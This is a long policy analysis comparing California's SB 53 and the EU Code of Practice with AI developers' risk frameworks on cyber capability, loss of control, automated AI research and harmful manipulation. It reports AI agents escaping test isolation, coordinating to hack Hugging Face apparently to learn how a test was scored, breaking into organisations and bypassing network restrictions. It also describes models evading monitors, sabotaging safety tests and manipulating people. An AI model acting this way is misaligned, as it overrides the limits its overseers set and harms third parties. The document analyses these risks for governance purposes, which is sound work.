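In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, claimed that OpenAI had breached SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The dispute was about how OpenAI's Preparedness Framework linked cyber capability to autonomy. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the model was the first to reach the framework's High level for cybersecurity. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring safeguards at that level to stop the model itself from acting harmfully, for instance by deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. It said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

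OpenAI replied that the safeguards were needed only when a model had High cyber capability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified the intent in GPT-5.3-Codex's safety report. It said the model lacked such autonomy, citing indirect tests and confirmation from internal experts.

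The critics rejected both parts of the reply. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of SB 53's sponsors, said the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project pointed out that an older and weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that the company should have settled any doubt about the wording before the release. Nolan also reported that OpenAI acknowledged having no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, which weakens its conclusion about the model.

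OpenAI had safeguards against human attackers. According to Fortune (2026), it limited high-risk cyber uses to vetted security professionals through a trusted-access programme and delayed full API access, which would have let customers automate the model at scale. These measures address the main danger in the Code's cyber-offence risk. The disputed safeguards concerned a model acting without a human in charge, which is the danger SB 53's clause covers.

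OpenAI's reading is partly reasonable, because SB 53 also combines cyberattacks with a lack of supervision. But long-range autonomy is too strict a test for lack of supervision, since an unsupervised attack can be over in minutes. OpenAI's own Tier 2 examples now include short, aggressive campaigns.

The statute's good-faith exception covers misleading statements but not a company's failure to follow its own framework, so OpenAI's main defence would have to be that its reading of the framework was correct. If the clarification materially changed the framework, OpenAI had to publish and justify the change.

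The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation when Nolan asked. OpenAI has since published the Frontier Governance Framework, whose section on safety mitigations doesn't tie any particular safeguard to a cyber tier. A complaint like the Midas Project's would be harder to bring under that document because it contains fewer specific promises for critics to enforce.

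## Loss of control and automated AI research

Both legal regimes cover loss of control, but few developers had a category by that name at the end of 2025. Most tracked narrower risks, such as autonomy, automated AI research, or misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta now each categorise these concerns differently. In 2026, agents run by OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers, so the mapping can be tested against real cases.

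### Evading control and losing it

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the research organisation Apollo Research, list *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) and the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) among several recent frameworks with obligations on loss of control. The two describe different events. Under SB 53, the test is whether the model evades control, while under the Code it is whether people can still direct, modify or shut down the model.

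A loss of control usually fits both the Code's description and SB 53's, but not always. If a company relies on a model for so long that nobody on its staff can still check or override its decisions, the Code applies because people have lost the ability to direct the model. SB 53's entry doesn't apply, because the model hasn't evaded anyone's control. If an agent leaves its test environment and engineers shut it down an hour later, it has evaded its developer's control, which satisfies SB 53's entry if the harm is large enough. Whether the Code applies is less clear, because the engineers couldn't direct the model for an hour but could still shut it down.

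SB 53 also mentions the user's control separately, so an agent that ignores a customer's order to stop has evaded control even if the developer could switch it off at any time. A developer that tests only whether its own staff can stop the model has tested for half of the entry.

Meta defines loss of control more narrowly than either legal regime. Under its definition, people must lose the ability to direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system and have no feasible way to regain it. This would exclude an agent that escaped for an hour before people regained control, even though it could do a lot of damage in that time. SB 53 sets no minimum duration for loss of control.

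### Crimes by an obedient agent

OpenAI puts SB 53's unsupervised crimes (murder, assault, extortion and theft) under loss of control. The match is imperfect, because a model can commit an unsupervised crime while doing exactly what its user wants. The choice is still understandable, since the Code has no better heading and a loss of control also involves a model acting unsupervised.

For example, a criminal might tell an agent to extort money from thousands of small businesses and then leave it unsupervised. The agent would be obeying its user throughout. OpenAI grades loss of control by a model's autonomy, its ability to deceive and its potential for unauthorised action. Its lowest tier describes a model that reliably completes complex tasks with many steps but falls short of expert humans, and deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted scenarios. Such a model might be capable enough to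 carry out the extortion. OpenAI would then have a category for the crime, but the model would remain in the lowest tier, so its rating would not reflect the danger.

Meta covers extortion and scams in its cybersecurity category. For violence, it has a provisional outcome called "physical autonomy", in which a model operates machines such as drones to injure people or destroy property. Its description of the ability a model would need repeats SB 53's phrase about human oversight word for word, so Meta evidently had the statute in mind. Meta has no working threshold for this outcome yet, but it mentions the idea of ruling the risk out if a model can't do a simple task in simulation, such as landing a drone on a particular piece of furniture.

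An agent that extorts money without hacking anyone has no obvious place among Google's misuse categories.

The crimes raise a further problem, because theft normally requires intent. If an agent pays the wrong account because of a software bug, it causes a loss, but a human who made the same mistake wouldn't be guilty of theft. Nobody has settled how a court would apply the intent requirement to a model. A developer can still test for the conduct by checking whether the agent takes money it has no permission to take.

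### The four arrangements

| Developer | Heading | What the levels measure | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Loss of control, including the listed crimes | Skill at long tasks combined with the ability to escape monitoring | Part of loss of control |
| Google DeepMind | Machine-learning research and misalignment | Stealth and situational awareness at the lower level, research ability at the upper ones | Two critical levels |
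| Anthropic | AI sabotage and loss of control | Capability, in tiers | Absent from the announced list |
| Meta | Loss of control | Whether a model could defeat safety testing or monitoring | A capability that enables loss of control |

OpenAI's Tier 2 describes a model that does the work of an expert human on complex, sustained tasks and can reliably evade detection, even when monitors read its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering). A Tier 3 model outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, works alone for long periods, and is so stealthy that monitoring can't rule out an escape from human control. Because both tiers require skill as well as stealth, a model that is very good at evading detection but works at the level of a mediocre engineer fits neither, although its developer should worry about it.

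OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, "outside of risks related to AI self-improvement", but none of the three descriptions mentions self-improvement. A reader looking for the settled part presumably has to turn to the Preparedness Framework, which has a category for it. The most developed part of OpenAI's legal category therefore seems to depend on the voluntary document. OpenAI is candid about the state of the science in calling the tiers exploratory, but the Code's requirement for measurable tiers already applies to loss of control.

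Google DeepMind puts misalignment and machine-learning research in one risk category. The lower, tracked level covers a model with enough situational awareness and stealth that, without further safeguards, Google can't rule out that it will significantly undermine human control. Situational awareness means the model can find and use relevant details of its own deployment, and stealth means it can get around basic oversight. Google periodically assesses the remaining risk from models at this level, including from high-risk use inside the company.

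Google's critical levels depend on research ability alone, so a very stealthy model with modest research skills stays at the tracked level, which covers significant rather than severe harm. Google may regard research skill as a good proxy for the general ability that a severe loss of control would require. That is plausible, but it leaves Google without a critical level for the behaviour that SB 53 lists.

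Anthropic announced that its compliance framework covers "AI sabotage and loss of control". Naming sabotage is useful because a model can commit it while seeming to be fully under control. For example, a coding agent could quietly weaken its employer's safety tests while completing every task it receives. OpenAI's Tier 2 examples include the same danger, without calling it sabotage, as hidden software flaws that survive expert review. Sabotage that undermines oversight fits the Code's entry easily. It is harder to classify under SB 53 until the model evades someone's control, so the mapping needs to include an explanation of how the sabotage would lead to evasion.

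Meta added loss of control in April 2026 and approached it from the other end. It doesn't list ways in which people might die, because it thinks many of these are unforeseeable. It lists failures of control and assumes that catastrophic harm would eventually follow. So far it has two such outcomes:

- **Loss of the ability to evaluate safety before deployment.** AI development might outrun the company's testing, or a model might behave differently in tests and in use.
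- **Loss of the ability to monitor a model in operation.** The model might disable its monitors or adapt its behaviour to avoid them.

A failed monitor gives an early warning, since a company can observe it long before it can count casualties. But Meta classes loss of containment as an "emerging" outcome, meaning the company has not yet set a threshold for it. Containment fails when, for instance, a model copies its own weights to another computer or acquires computing power without permission. This kind of escape is the clearest example of "evading the control" of a developer, so Meta's category is unfinished where it comes closest to California's wording.

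### Should a model's tendencies affect its tier?

With weapons and most cyberattacks, a human intends the harm and uses the model's skill to cause it, so developers can reasonably set thresholds based on ability. In a loss of control, no human intends the harm, so the risk also depends on how the model tends to behave. A model that could deceive its developer but almost never does is less dangerous than an equally able one that often does. The Code therefore lists tendencies among its sources of risk, including "lawlessness", resistance to changes in the model's goals, power-seeking, and collusion with other AI systems.

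Developers still have good reasons to set the tier by capability. Both regimes call for capability thresholds, and capability is easier to measure than a model's tendencies, because a model that recognises a test can behave well until the test is over. The Code's definition of deception includes this behaviour.

Rare tendencies are hard to find even in a model that isn't hiding anything. Suppose a model tries to escape its restrictions in one task out of 100,000. A test of 1,000 tasks has a 99% chance of finding nothing. If the company then runs a million tasks a day, it should expect about ten attempts daily.

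The objection to a tier based only on ability is that every strong model will eventually reach it. The tier then can't distinguish trustworthy models from untrustworthy ones, and a company has less reason to invest in making its models trustworthy. The developers have tried to use evidence of both ability and trustworthiness, at different stages.

Google sets the level by the model's ability and considers its tendencies when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. At the tracked level, Google may accept the risk solely because the model is "very unlikely" to have the tendencies needed for significant harm. At the critical research levels, Google considers tendencies among other factors, but they can't replace adequate safeguards.

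Meta first checks whether a model has reached a capability checkpoint, for instance by consistently completing software tasks that would take a professional two hours or more, or by carrying out a hidden side task without spoiling its main one. Meta applies its more realistic tests and its limits on tendencies only to models that reach the checkpoint. Its illustrative limits are a score of at least 40% on MASK, a test of honesty, and at most 50% on a test called Agent Misalignment. If the second score counts harmful responses, a model could respond harmfully in half the scenarios and still pass. Meta says the numbers may change and that it also considers other evidence.

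A model's capabilities should determine its tier, and evidence of bad tendencies should count for more than evidence of good ones. A developer learns much more when a model tries to deceive its testers than when a model that can recognise tests behaves well in one. Good behaviour should therefore lower the estimated risk only when it is observed in conditions the model couldn't distinguish from real use, or over a long record of real use. Google's policy already provides for some of this, because it takes the history of related events into account.

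### Where automated AI research belongs

Neither legal regime treats automated AI research as a separate risk, so developers that track it have to either classify it under one of the legal risk categories or track it voluntarily, outside those categories.

The argument for placing automated AI research under loss of control is that research by itself injures nobody, but matters legally because of what it could cause. Meta describes one possible path to harm, in which new capabilities and behaviours appear faster than the company can evaluate them. SB 53 requires an incident in which a model does something harmful, and a faster training programme doesn't meet that requirement. Treating the research as a cause also avoids counting the same danger twice and fits the reasoning of the Code's drafters, who wanted to list risks rather than capabilities.

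Loss of control is only one possible result of automated AI research. Even if an AI system automated a company's research and obeyed its managers perfectly, the company might produce a model capable of weapons design years earlier than expected, before anyone had prepared safeguards. A thief who stole the system could do the same. Google gives this broader reason for its own category, saying that research ability can increase misuse and "structural" risks as well as misalignment, and can reduce society's capacity to manage AI risks in general.

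Google's separate category for automated AI research also has practical consequences. One critical level applies once a model *has been used* to accelerate AI progress substantially beyond historical rates. The other applies when a model can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost. Google recommends stronger protection against theft at these levels than at any of its misuse levels. If a company treated automated research as part of loss of control and based the threshold on stealth, a research system that follows instructions might never trigger such protection.

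Google uses its own rate of progress as evidence, alongside ordinary tests, because it doesn't expect anyone to try much harder than Google itself to speed up AI research with its models. By contrast, an outsider can try harder than the developer to get weapons advice from a model. The acceleration level describes something that has already happened, so the safeguards could arrive late unless Google's earlier alert threshold works.

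Google doesn't quantify "substantially accelerating". Meta uses nearly the same phrase but gives a rule for it: progress has accelerated if a model saturates benchmarks in several important fields within six months of their release, and this happens with at least two recent benchmarks in each field within 18 months. Outsiders can check this rule, but it measures progress and not its cause. Models might saturate benchmarks quickly because companies bought more computing power, or because the benchmarks were easy.

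*Advanced AI Framework* (2026), Anthropic's June proposal for government rules, lists four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research and development "in key domains" that could accelerate or amplify the other three. The last category isn't limited to AI research, so it could include automated biology. Developers would have to test for all four risks, publish a summary of the results, and assess each risk in a public report at least every six months.

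There is a stronger case for giving automated AI research its own heading in a list of risks than for any other capability that amplifies risks, because it affects how soon all the others arrive. The Code lists 14 such capabilities, including long-term planning and tool use, and a list with a heading for each would be useless.

Anthropic's proposal follows SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, so developers would have to test for automated research and report on it, but it wouldn't count as a harm in itself. This arrangement seems better, with automated research given its own heading in the testing programme and linked to loss of control, cyber and weapons in the legal mapping. Oddly, the list in Anthropic's December 2025 announcement of its compliance framework doesn't mention automated research.

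Signatories of the Code already have to report a little about automated AI research. Each Model Report must describe in general terms how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI systems. This lets the AI Office see whether a company is automating its research, even if the company has no risk category for it.

### The break-ins by developers' own agents

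From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) and Fortune's coverage. The agents were taking part in a test of their cyber abilities. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored.

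Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, in incidents dating back to April, Anadolu Agency (July 2026) reported. The company later disclosed a fourth hacking incident, according to Reuters (September 2026). On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in a training run got past network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India (September 2026) reported. OpenAI stopped the run.

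The Hugging Face attack appears to involve two kinds of conduct listed in SB 53. The agents escaped the limits their developer had set, and they carried out a cyberattack that nobody at OpenAI seems to have supervised, since the company identified the agents only a week after the attack ended. But as far as is publicly known, the harm fell short of the law's threshold, because neither this attack nor the others injured anyone or cost anything close to $1 billion.

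That answers whether the attack was a catastrophe, but a catastrophic *risk* concerns what could happen next. After July 2026, a developer can hardly claim that nobody could foresee that agents might leave a test and attack a third party. It would have to argue that the possible damage is too small or too unlikely to be material, and it would need evidence for that when hundreds of agents are acting together.

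The attack also exposes a gap in the scope of developers' frameworks. SB 53 covers the development of a model as well as its deployment. OpenAI's compliance framework includes development in its definition of risk, but applies its assessment process to models deployed externally and "in some cases internally". Google requires a decision on the remaining risk of misalignment before external release and high-risk internal use, but not before further development. A test or a training run could therefore fall outside both companies' processes. Meta's highest risk level does include dangers during development, but Meta has not finished defining a threshold for a failure of containment.

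### Who has to be told

SB 53 requires a developer to report any "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The definition has four entries, and most of them depend on injury or very large losses:

| Entry in SB 53 | The Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, resulting in death or bodily injury | No known injury |
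| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | Harm apparently far below the threshold |
| Loss of control causing death or bodily injury | No known injury |
| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, and so demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

Only the deception entry could realistically make the episode reportable. OpenAI was testing for cyber ability, not deception, so the exception for tests probably doesn't apply. The agents got around their isolation and used a channel that OpenAI hadn't approved. It is less certain that this was a "deceptive technique", because an agent can get past a barrier without making anyone believe anything false. The Code's definition of deception would help, because it includes behaviour aimed at evading oversight, but SB 53 doesn't define the term. A developer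 would also have to decide that the episode demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The instruction to construe the act liberally favours reporting, though a company could reasonably defend a decision not to report.

If the entry applies and OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, its report was due by 4 August. A shorter, 24-hour deadline applies to incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

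Europe's rules fit these cases much better. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security*, a signatory must send an initial report to the AI Office, and to national authorities where applicable, within a period that depends on the harm:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and a model's copying of its own weights
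- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations

No minimum number of victims applies, and a reasonable suspicion that the model was involved is enough to require a report. The Hugging Face attack looks like a serious cybersecurity breach, which would have made OpenAI's initial report due by 25 July. An intermediate report is due within four weeks after that if the incident remains unresolved, and a final one within 60 days of its resolution. Anthropic's break-ins probably qualify as well. Their dates alone don't show that Anthropic missed a deadline, because the reporting period begins when the company learns of its model's involvement. The Commission's enforcement powers started only on 2 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's timetable.

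The September episode at OpenAI may be only a "near miss", the Code's term for a serious incident that could have happened but didn't. Signatories don't have to report near misses separately, but they may have to update their Model Report if a near miss materially undermines their reasons for considering the risk acceptable. This includes near misses with similar models, so an escape at OpenAI can give Anthropic or Google a reason to revise its own assessment. SB 53's incident rules have no comparable provision.

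The companies' public disclosures don't replace a report to either authority. Outsiders can't obtain the Californian reports, because the state exempts them from its Public Records Act. The Office of Emergency Services will publish its first summary, with anonymised and combined information, from 1 January 2027. The Code doesn't require signatories to publish their incident reports. Members of the public can also submit reports in California, so the victim of an attack doesn't have to wait for the developer to decide that the attack qualifies.

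Anthropic's June proposal would change the Californian definition in only one relevant way, by making theft of a model's weights reportable even if no one is injured. A loss of control would still be reportable only if it killed or injured someone. Anthropic's own break-ins, as publicly described, would qualify only if they met the deception entry. A rule modelled on the Code's five-day category would cover them directly.

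## Harmful manipulation

Harmful manipulation is the clearest difference between the two regimes. Every signatory of the Code's Safety and Security chapter must assess it as one of four specified systemic risks, but SB 53's list of model behaviours doesn't include it. Developers therefore need a harmful manipulation category mainly for Europe. At the end of 2025, Google had one, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon did not.

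### Where persuasion becomes manipulation

In the Code, Samwald and colleagues define the risk as "enabling the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs". The distortion can work through persuasion, deception or messages tailored to each person, and its target must be either a large population or someone who makes high-stakes decisions. They emphasise conversations with several turns and influence that people don't notice or can't reasonably detect. They also mention damage to democratic processes and fundamental rights, including exploitation based on protected characteristics such as ethnicity or religion.

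The Code has no test for telling distortion from ordinary persuasion, but Google DeepMind researchers offer one in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026). They treat manipulation as a harmful kind of persuasion. Rational persuasion openly offers facts and reasons, and works only if they hold up when the listener examines them. Manipulation bypasses or weakens the listener's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. Deception is the special case in which the manipulator deliberately causes a false belief.

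Suppose a chatbot urges a pensioner to move her savings into a risky fund. If it honestly compares the fund's returns, fees and worst years with those of her current fund, it is persuading her rationally, but if it falsely tells her that the offer ends tonight, it is manipulating her. How the fund later performs does not change either classification.

Akbulut and colleagues would say the false deadline causes "process harm", because it undermines her judgement whatever happens to the money. It causes "outcome harm" only if it works and the result is bad for her. They read the AI Act and the Code as defining manipulation mainly by outcomes. For example, Article 5 of the Act bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where these cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Article 5 is separate from the Act's rules on systemic risk.

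The Code's definition is wider than the researchers' in one respect. It includes significantly enhancing capabilities for persuasion, so a signatory can't ignore a highly persuasive model just because its statements in tests were true. Someone else could use the same capability to spread falsehoods. But the Code still requires that the manipulation target large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, so the pensioner's case alone would be too small.

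### How manipulation can still fall under SB 53

A campaign that swings an election is outside SB 53 however much damage it does. But a model can also use manipulation to commit one of the acts on the statutory list:

| Case | Listed act | What could keep it outside SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| An agent poses as a finance director and persuades bank staff to transfer $1.2 billion | Theft by false pretence | Meaningful human oversight of the agent |
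| An agent threatens to expose the secrets of thousands of people unless they pay | Extortion | Human oversight; many small payments may not be a single incident |
| An agent talks an employee into revealing a password, then destroys the company's data | Cyberattack | Human oversight; a loss of $1 billion or less |
| A model persuades an engineer to switch off its monitoring | Evading the developer's control | No mass casualties or billion-dollar loss follows |
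| A model spreads a false rumour that causes a deadly stampede | None, unless the conduct would be murder or assault | The closed list |

Theft by false pretence generally means obtaining someone's property by knowingly telling them something false that they rely on. It covers lies but not pressure or flattery that uses only true statements. Ordinary scams may also fail the single-incident condition because each victim could count as a separate incident. The bank transfer fits much better because a single deception causes the whole loss.

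For California, a developer can leave out political persuasion but should test whether an unsupervised agent can defraud people. OpenAI's framework puts extortion and theft under loss of control, where its examples of deception concern testers, reviewers and monitoring systems. A model's ability to deceive the public would fit better under harmful manipulation, but OpenAI has no tiers for that risk. A model that is very good at fraud could therefore avoid a high rating in either category.

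### OpenAI's removal and return of the topic

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, listed persuasion as a tracked risk, graded from low to critical. The company removed the category in April 2025, saying that persuasion didn't meet its criteria for risks of severe harm and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations.

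The removal made sense in a framework for risks of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, since a manipulated election needn't cause either. But the Code sets no minimum level of harm for its four specified risks, so a signatory can't drop one for that reason.

OpenAI restored harmful manipulation as a risk category in its compliance framework of May 2026, but defined it more narrowly than the Code does. OpenAI mentions influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion or undermine democratic processes, but not the manipulation of high-stakes decision-makers. If a lobbyist used a model over several months to mislead one minister about a drug's safety, the Code's definition would cover the case, but none of OpenAI's examples resemble it. OpenAI's definition could still cover it, because the examples follow the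 general phrase "strategic distortion of human behavior".

OpenAI calls its approach to harmful manipulation exploratory and doesn't define any risk tiers for it, although the framework's section on risk tiers has a heading for harmful manipulation and warns there that "this risk tier" may change substantially. OpenAI says it currently estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three risks, but is still at an early stage of developing an approach for this one.

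The company believes monitoring after release may be a better remedy than testing before it. A good argument for this is that an influence operation may consist of thousands of messages that each look harmless, such as a friendly comment about a hospital closure. The harm comes from the false identities behind the messages and the coordination between them, which a company may be able to detect by comparing accounts but not by testing one conversation.

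Monitoring, though, begins after people have access to the model, and it can miss what they do with the text on other companies' platforms. It also won't work for models that people download and run on their own computers.

### Google, Anthropic and Meta

Google has had a capability level for harmful manipulation since September 2025. In version 3.1 of its framework, Google DeepMind says a model reaches the level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in identified high-stakes contexts, reasonably resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale. The company still marks the level as exploratory. The framework doesn't list the contexts or specify how large a change must be to count as substantial.

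The level covers only misuse, so it leaves out a model that manipulates its users without anyone intending it to. The Code's definition doesn't clearly include this case either, because it concerns "enabling" distortion. However, the Code lists a tendency to manipulate among the sources of risk that a signatory should consider.

Google recommends the same protection against theft for models at this level as for models at its weapons and cyber levels. It decided against more expensive security because the harm would develop more slowly and society could defend itself against large-scale misuse. These considerations are reasonable for a long disinformation campaign but weaker for a false message on election day, when there may be no time to correct it.

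Anthropic's position is less clear. Its December 2025 announcement of its compliance framework doesn't list manipulation among the risks, but the announcement was about SB 53, so the omission isn't evidence that Anthropic skips the European assessment. Akbulut and colleagues also count Anthropic among the developers that refer to manipulation or related concepts in documents such as model cards. But referring to manipulation doesn't set a threshold for it, and the thresholds that matter most in Anthropic's 2026 system cards, such as CB-1 and CB-2, concern other dangers. As a signatory, Anthropic must assess manipulation in each Model Report it gives the AI Office, but outsiders can't read these reports.

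Meta's 2026 framework doesn't list manipulation, which is consistent with Meta's criteria because gradual changes in public opinion are neither instantaneous nor clearly irremediable. Meta does cover scams that rely on false relationships, so it addresses some of the manipulation that could count as theft under SB 53. The framework doesn't cover political manipulation, but the AI Act binds Meta even though the company hasn't signed the Code.

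### Google's experiments on manipulation

Two large studies with human participants show how much a developer can learn before release. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments with Gemini 3 Pro and 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, covering public policy, finance and health.

Participants first rated their view on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read information cards, and the rest chatted with the model for at least five exchanges. Both the cards and the model favoured one side. The researchers gave the model a hidden goal in every conversation. In one version they also told it to use manipulative techniques, and in the other they told it not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant.

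Afterwards, participants rated their view again and had a chance to act on it. In the policy experiments, for example, they could sign a petition and give part of a $3 bonus to a campaign group. In the finance experiments, they could stake a bonus on their chosen investments. The campaign groups and funds were fictitious, as the researchers later explained.

The results varied by subject:

- **Public policy:** Both versions of the model changed opinions and won petition signatures more often than the cards did. The two versions didn't differ significantly from each other.
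- **Finance:** Both versions beat the cards at changing opinions and at getting people to stake money. The version with manipulative instructions was better at strengthening views that people already leaned towards.
- **Health:** The manipulative version was best at reversing people's preferences. The other version was worse than the cards at strengthening existing ones.

The researchers also used a language model to search the policy conversations for eight manipulative techniques, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3% of the tested model's responses when it had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it didn't. The instructions did not make the model significantly more effective at changing opinions on policy.

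For anyone designing a tier, counting manipulative techniques is easier than measuring their effect on people, but the count doesn't reliably predict the effect. The model also used more manipulative techniques in synthetic conversations than with real people, so simulated participants can't easily replace real ones.

The experiments have two important limits as evidence for the Code. First, researchers can't ethically cause serious harm to test whether a model could, so they recorded changes in belief and small payments. They call the result "persuasive efficacy" because it doesn't separate the effects of manipulation from those of honest argument. Second, every outcome in every subject area differed between at least two of the three countries, and most comparisons between India and the other two showed a difference. None of the three is in the EU, so a signatory would need a reason to think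 the results apply there.

### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured persuasion rather than manipulation. The team, mainly from the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, released the preprint in June 2026 and later added a follow-up from September. The preprint covers four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people who were the targets of persuasion.

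In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy position, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted about 14 minutes. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Another group of persuaders were professional canvassers, who had typically already held about 10,000 conversations.

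| Persuader | Average shift in opinion, in points out of 100, compared with a neutral chat |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI, average of the first two experiments | 13.9 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place, but their improvement wasn't statistically significant. No individual persuader in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI's after the researchers adjusted for chance variation.

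The AI's main advantage seems to be the amount of information it can produce. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. The limit also cut checkable factual claims from about 37 to about 12 per conversation.

Across groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of *accurate* claims did. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether participants felt the persuader had made things up. This supports the Code's decision to include persuasion in its definition, because the ability that makes an honest model convincing would also help a dishonest one.

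In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 and professional fundraisers asked people to donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, Claude raised donations by 21.3 pence per person and the fundraisers by 6.6 pence. The experiment used this model because it had been the most persuasive in the earlier experiments. Its developer, Anthropic, doesn't include manipulation in its announced list of compliance risks.

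When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in the first three experiments again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision about four and a half months later.

A shift of 1.9 points can't be converted into votes, and paid participants who talk politics for 14 minutes aren't typical of the public. The researchers point out that reach may matter more than persuasiveness, since a campaign has to get people into the conversation first. That supports OpenAI's view that much of the harm depends on deployment. But developers may still be able to measure the capability, and the Code requires tiers based on capability.

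### Whether a category can do without tiers

The Code requires tiers to be measurable and based on capability, with at least one that the model hasn't reached. It allows other criteria only if tiers are unsuitable *and* the risk isn't one of the four specified ones. Harmful manipulation is one of those four, so OpenAI can't use this exception even if it is right that tiers don't suit manipulation.

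OpenAI's best defence is that the science is too young to support a threshold that isn't arbitrary. The Code's recitals acknowledge that finding the most effective safety methods is an evolving challenge, and they favour recognising alternatives that achieve equal or better results. The Code also requires tiers to be "appropriate", and a company might reasonably argue that an arbitrary threshold would be worse than none, because a model just below it would look safe for no good reason.

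The counterargument relies on the same recitals. Under them, an alternative approach counts only if a company can *demonstrate* equal or better outcomes, and OpenAI says only that monitoring "may be" the best approach. The recitals also apply the precautionary principle to risks that science can't yet fully assess, so a lack of data is a reason for more caution. And the Code already requires monitoring after release in addition to tiers, so a company that offers monitoring in place of tiers is offering something it already has to do.

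OpenAI's own practice weakens the defence further. It published its loss-of-control tiers even though it calls most of them exploratory too. It also used to grade persuasion, and Google has a level for manipulation that it describes as provisional. The Code lets a signatory revise its tiers as long as it records what changed and why.

A category without tiers therefore doesn't meet the Code's requirement. OpenAI's public document is only a summary, and the full version sent to the AI Office could contain tiers, though the company's description of its approach makes this unlikely. The missing estimate of probability and severity is harder to excuse, because the Code allows one as simple as "moderate".

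Google comes closer to compliance but may still fall short. It defines its level by capability, and a single level is enough if it has not been reached. But it is doubtful whether the level can be measured, because Google does not give a figure for "substantially" or list the contexts.

The companies can discuss such problems in the Signatory Taskforce, which the Code's signatories set up to help them apply the Code coherently and which the AI Office chairs, according to the European Commission. CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy, summarised the meeting of 17 July 2026 in *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. The AI Office explained at the meeting how analysing the use of released models can support monitoring and risk assessment, and said this information can complement evaluations before release. That supports OpenAI's interest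 in monitoring, but not the idea that monitoring can replace tests.

The meeting also covered "marginal-risk" clauses, which let a company consider going ahead with more capable models because competitors have deployed potentially unsafe ones. CADE reports that the AI Office wants companies to use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards. The clauses are tempting to use for manipulation risk because, if several companies' models are already more persuasive than human experts, each company can argue that its next model adds little risk.

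Workable tiers needn't be sophisticated. As an illustration, a signatory could use these three:

1. The model changes opinions less than skilled human persuaders do in the same test.
2. It changes them more than skilled persuaders do.
3. The effect of one conversation is still at least five points after six months, or the model can reliably mislead experienced officials in realistic simulations of their work.

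The evidence from Hackenburg and colleagues would put today's leading models in the second tier. Their remaining effect of 1.9 points does not meet the first condition for the third tier, and neither study tested the second condition. The five-point figure is arbitrary and a company might choose a better one, but the company could measure the result and explain its choice to the AI Office.

Cost is a more serious objection than scientific uncertainty, because each study needed thousands of participants. The Code reduces this burden somewhat because it lets a signatory rely on an earlier model's assessment if the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks and there is no other reason to expect more risk. A company would then need a new study mainly when a model was noticeably more capable than the earlier one.

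## Checking the mapping for gaps

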